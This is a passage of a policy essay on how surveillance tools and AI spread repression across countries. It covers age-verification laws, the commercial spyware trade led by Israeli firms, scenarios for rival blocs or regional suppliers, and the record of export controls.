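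The latest report also describes a rule that spread quickly from a democracy. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, the first of its kind, took effect in December 2025. By June 2026, ten of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or introduced age checks for social media or similar content. Turkey's version, which parliament passed in April, would verify everyone's age through a state identity system, so the government could link each account to a real name. Turkish police regularly arrest people for criticising the president online. Turkey may have wanted such a system anyway, but Australia's example made it easier to defend. Other governments can put a country's laws to repressive use even if that country isn't a superpower and intends no harm.

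### Spyware for sale

Commercial spyware shows how far a dangerous tool can spread when no state controls the supply. Spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, breaks into a phone and reads messages on the device itself, so encryption doesn't protect them. In a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot found that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 democracies. Companies based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74.

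Israel, with about ten million people, is too small to dominate the world through AI or any other means. Its companies still became the leading sellers of spyware because they were good at one narrow task. Their customers generally chose the targets, which in several countries included journalists and opposition politicians.

The expensive part of making spyware is finding security flaws that nobody has fixed. In 2024 one broker offered up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. If AI made such flaws much cheaper to find, small companies could compete with NSO, and poor governments could afford to watch many more people. Phone makers could use the same AI to fix the flaws first, but hundreds of millions of people have older or cheaper phones that don't receive updates, and they would be the easiest to spy on.

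### More than two futures

ChinAI's Jeffrey Ding accuses Anthropic of offering a false choice between democratic AI and authoritarian rule, and compares that framing to the thinking of religious fanatics. The charge is a little unfair, since scenario writers simplify on purpose. But *2028* uses its two scenarios to argue for particular policies, and readers could easily conclude that anything short of a large American lead means defeat. Ding writes that he would have liked to sketch several more likely futures but didn't have time.

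Three are fairly easy to describe, and they could occur together. The entries below are judgements based on how the four routes work.

| Future | Coercion | Supply | Direct reach | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs | Possible within a bloc, but members can threaten to switch | High, because each side wants to keep its clients | Each leading state watches users of its own services | Mostly within blocs |
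| Regional suppliers | Weak | High, with many sellers | Divided among many states | Mostly of neighbours |
| Agreed limits on exports | Much the same as before | Lower, if the main sellers join | Much the same as before | Much the same as before |

A world of rival blocs would resemble the Cold War, when both sides helped friendly governments control their people. The Stasi advised the security services of countries such as Ethiopia and South Yemen. The United States trained foreign police until Congress ended the programme in 1974, after reports that some of the police forces tortured prisoners. A great power that fears losing a client has little reason to ask how the client uses the equipment it supplies. Clients can play the great powers off against each other, which protects their independence but may do nothing for their citizens.

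Regional suppliers already exist. Israeli companies sell spyware, and Russian companies have sold systems for intercepting communications to several former Soviet states. Many democracies are potential customers too. Carrozza and colleagues mention interest in facial recognition and "safe city" systems in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, and suggest that the buyers share a desire for more control rather than an ideology. They add that once a government connects cameras to its national identity database, a later government will find the system hard to remove.

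International agreements to limit exports have a mixed record. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls, agreed to control exports of some spyware and internet-monitoring equipment. But each member decides which sales to approve, and neither China nor Israel belongs. More than 20 governments backed a voluntary code on commercial spyware in April 2025, but Israel did not.

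The United States has achieved more by acting alone. It blacklisted NSO in 2021, which badly damaged the company, and similar pressure helped push the Canadian firm Sandvine out of dozens of undemocratic countries. But the US government also buys spyware. In 2025 its immigration agency revived a contract with Paragon, another Israeli-founded spyware company, and American investors bought control of NSO.

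Export limits would work best on systems that need installation, repairs and updates, because the seller has to stay involved for years, but they would do little about open-weight models. Stopping companies such as Geedge would require either China's cooperation or enough pressure on their suppliers. Pakistan's firewall used hardware and software from American and French companies, so Western governments could make some Chinese systems harder to build without Beijing's agreement.
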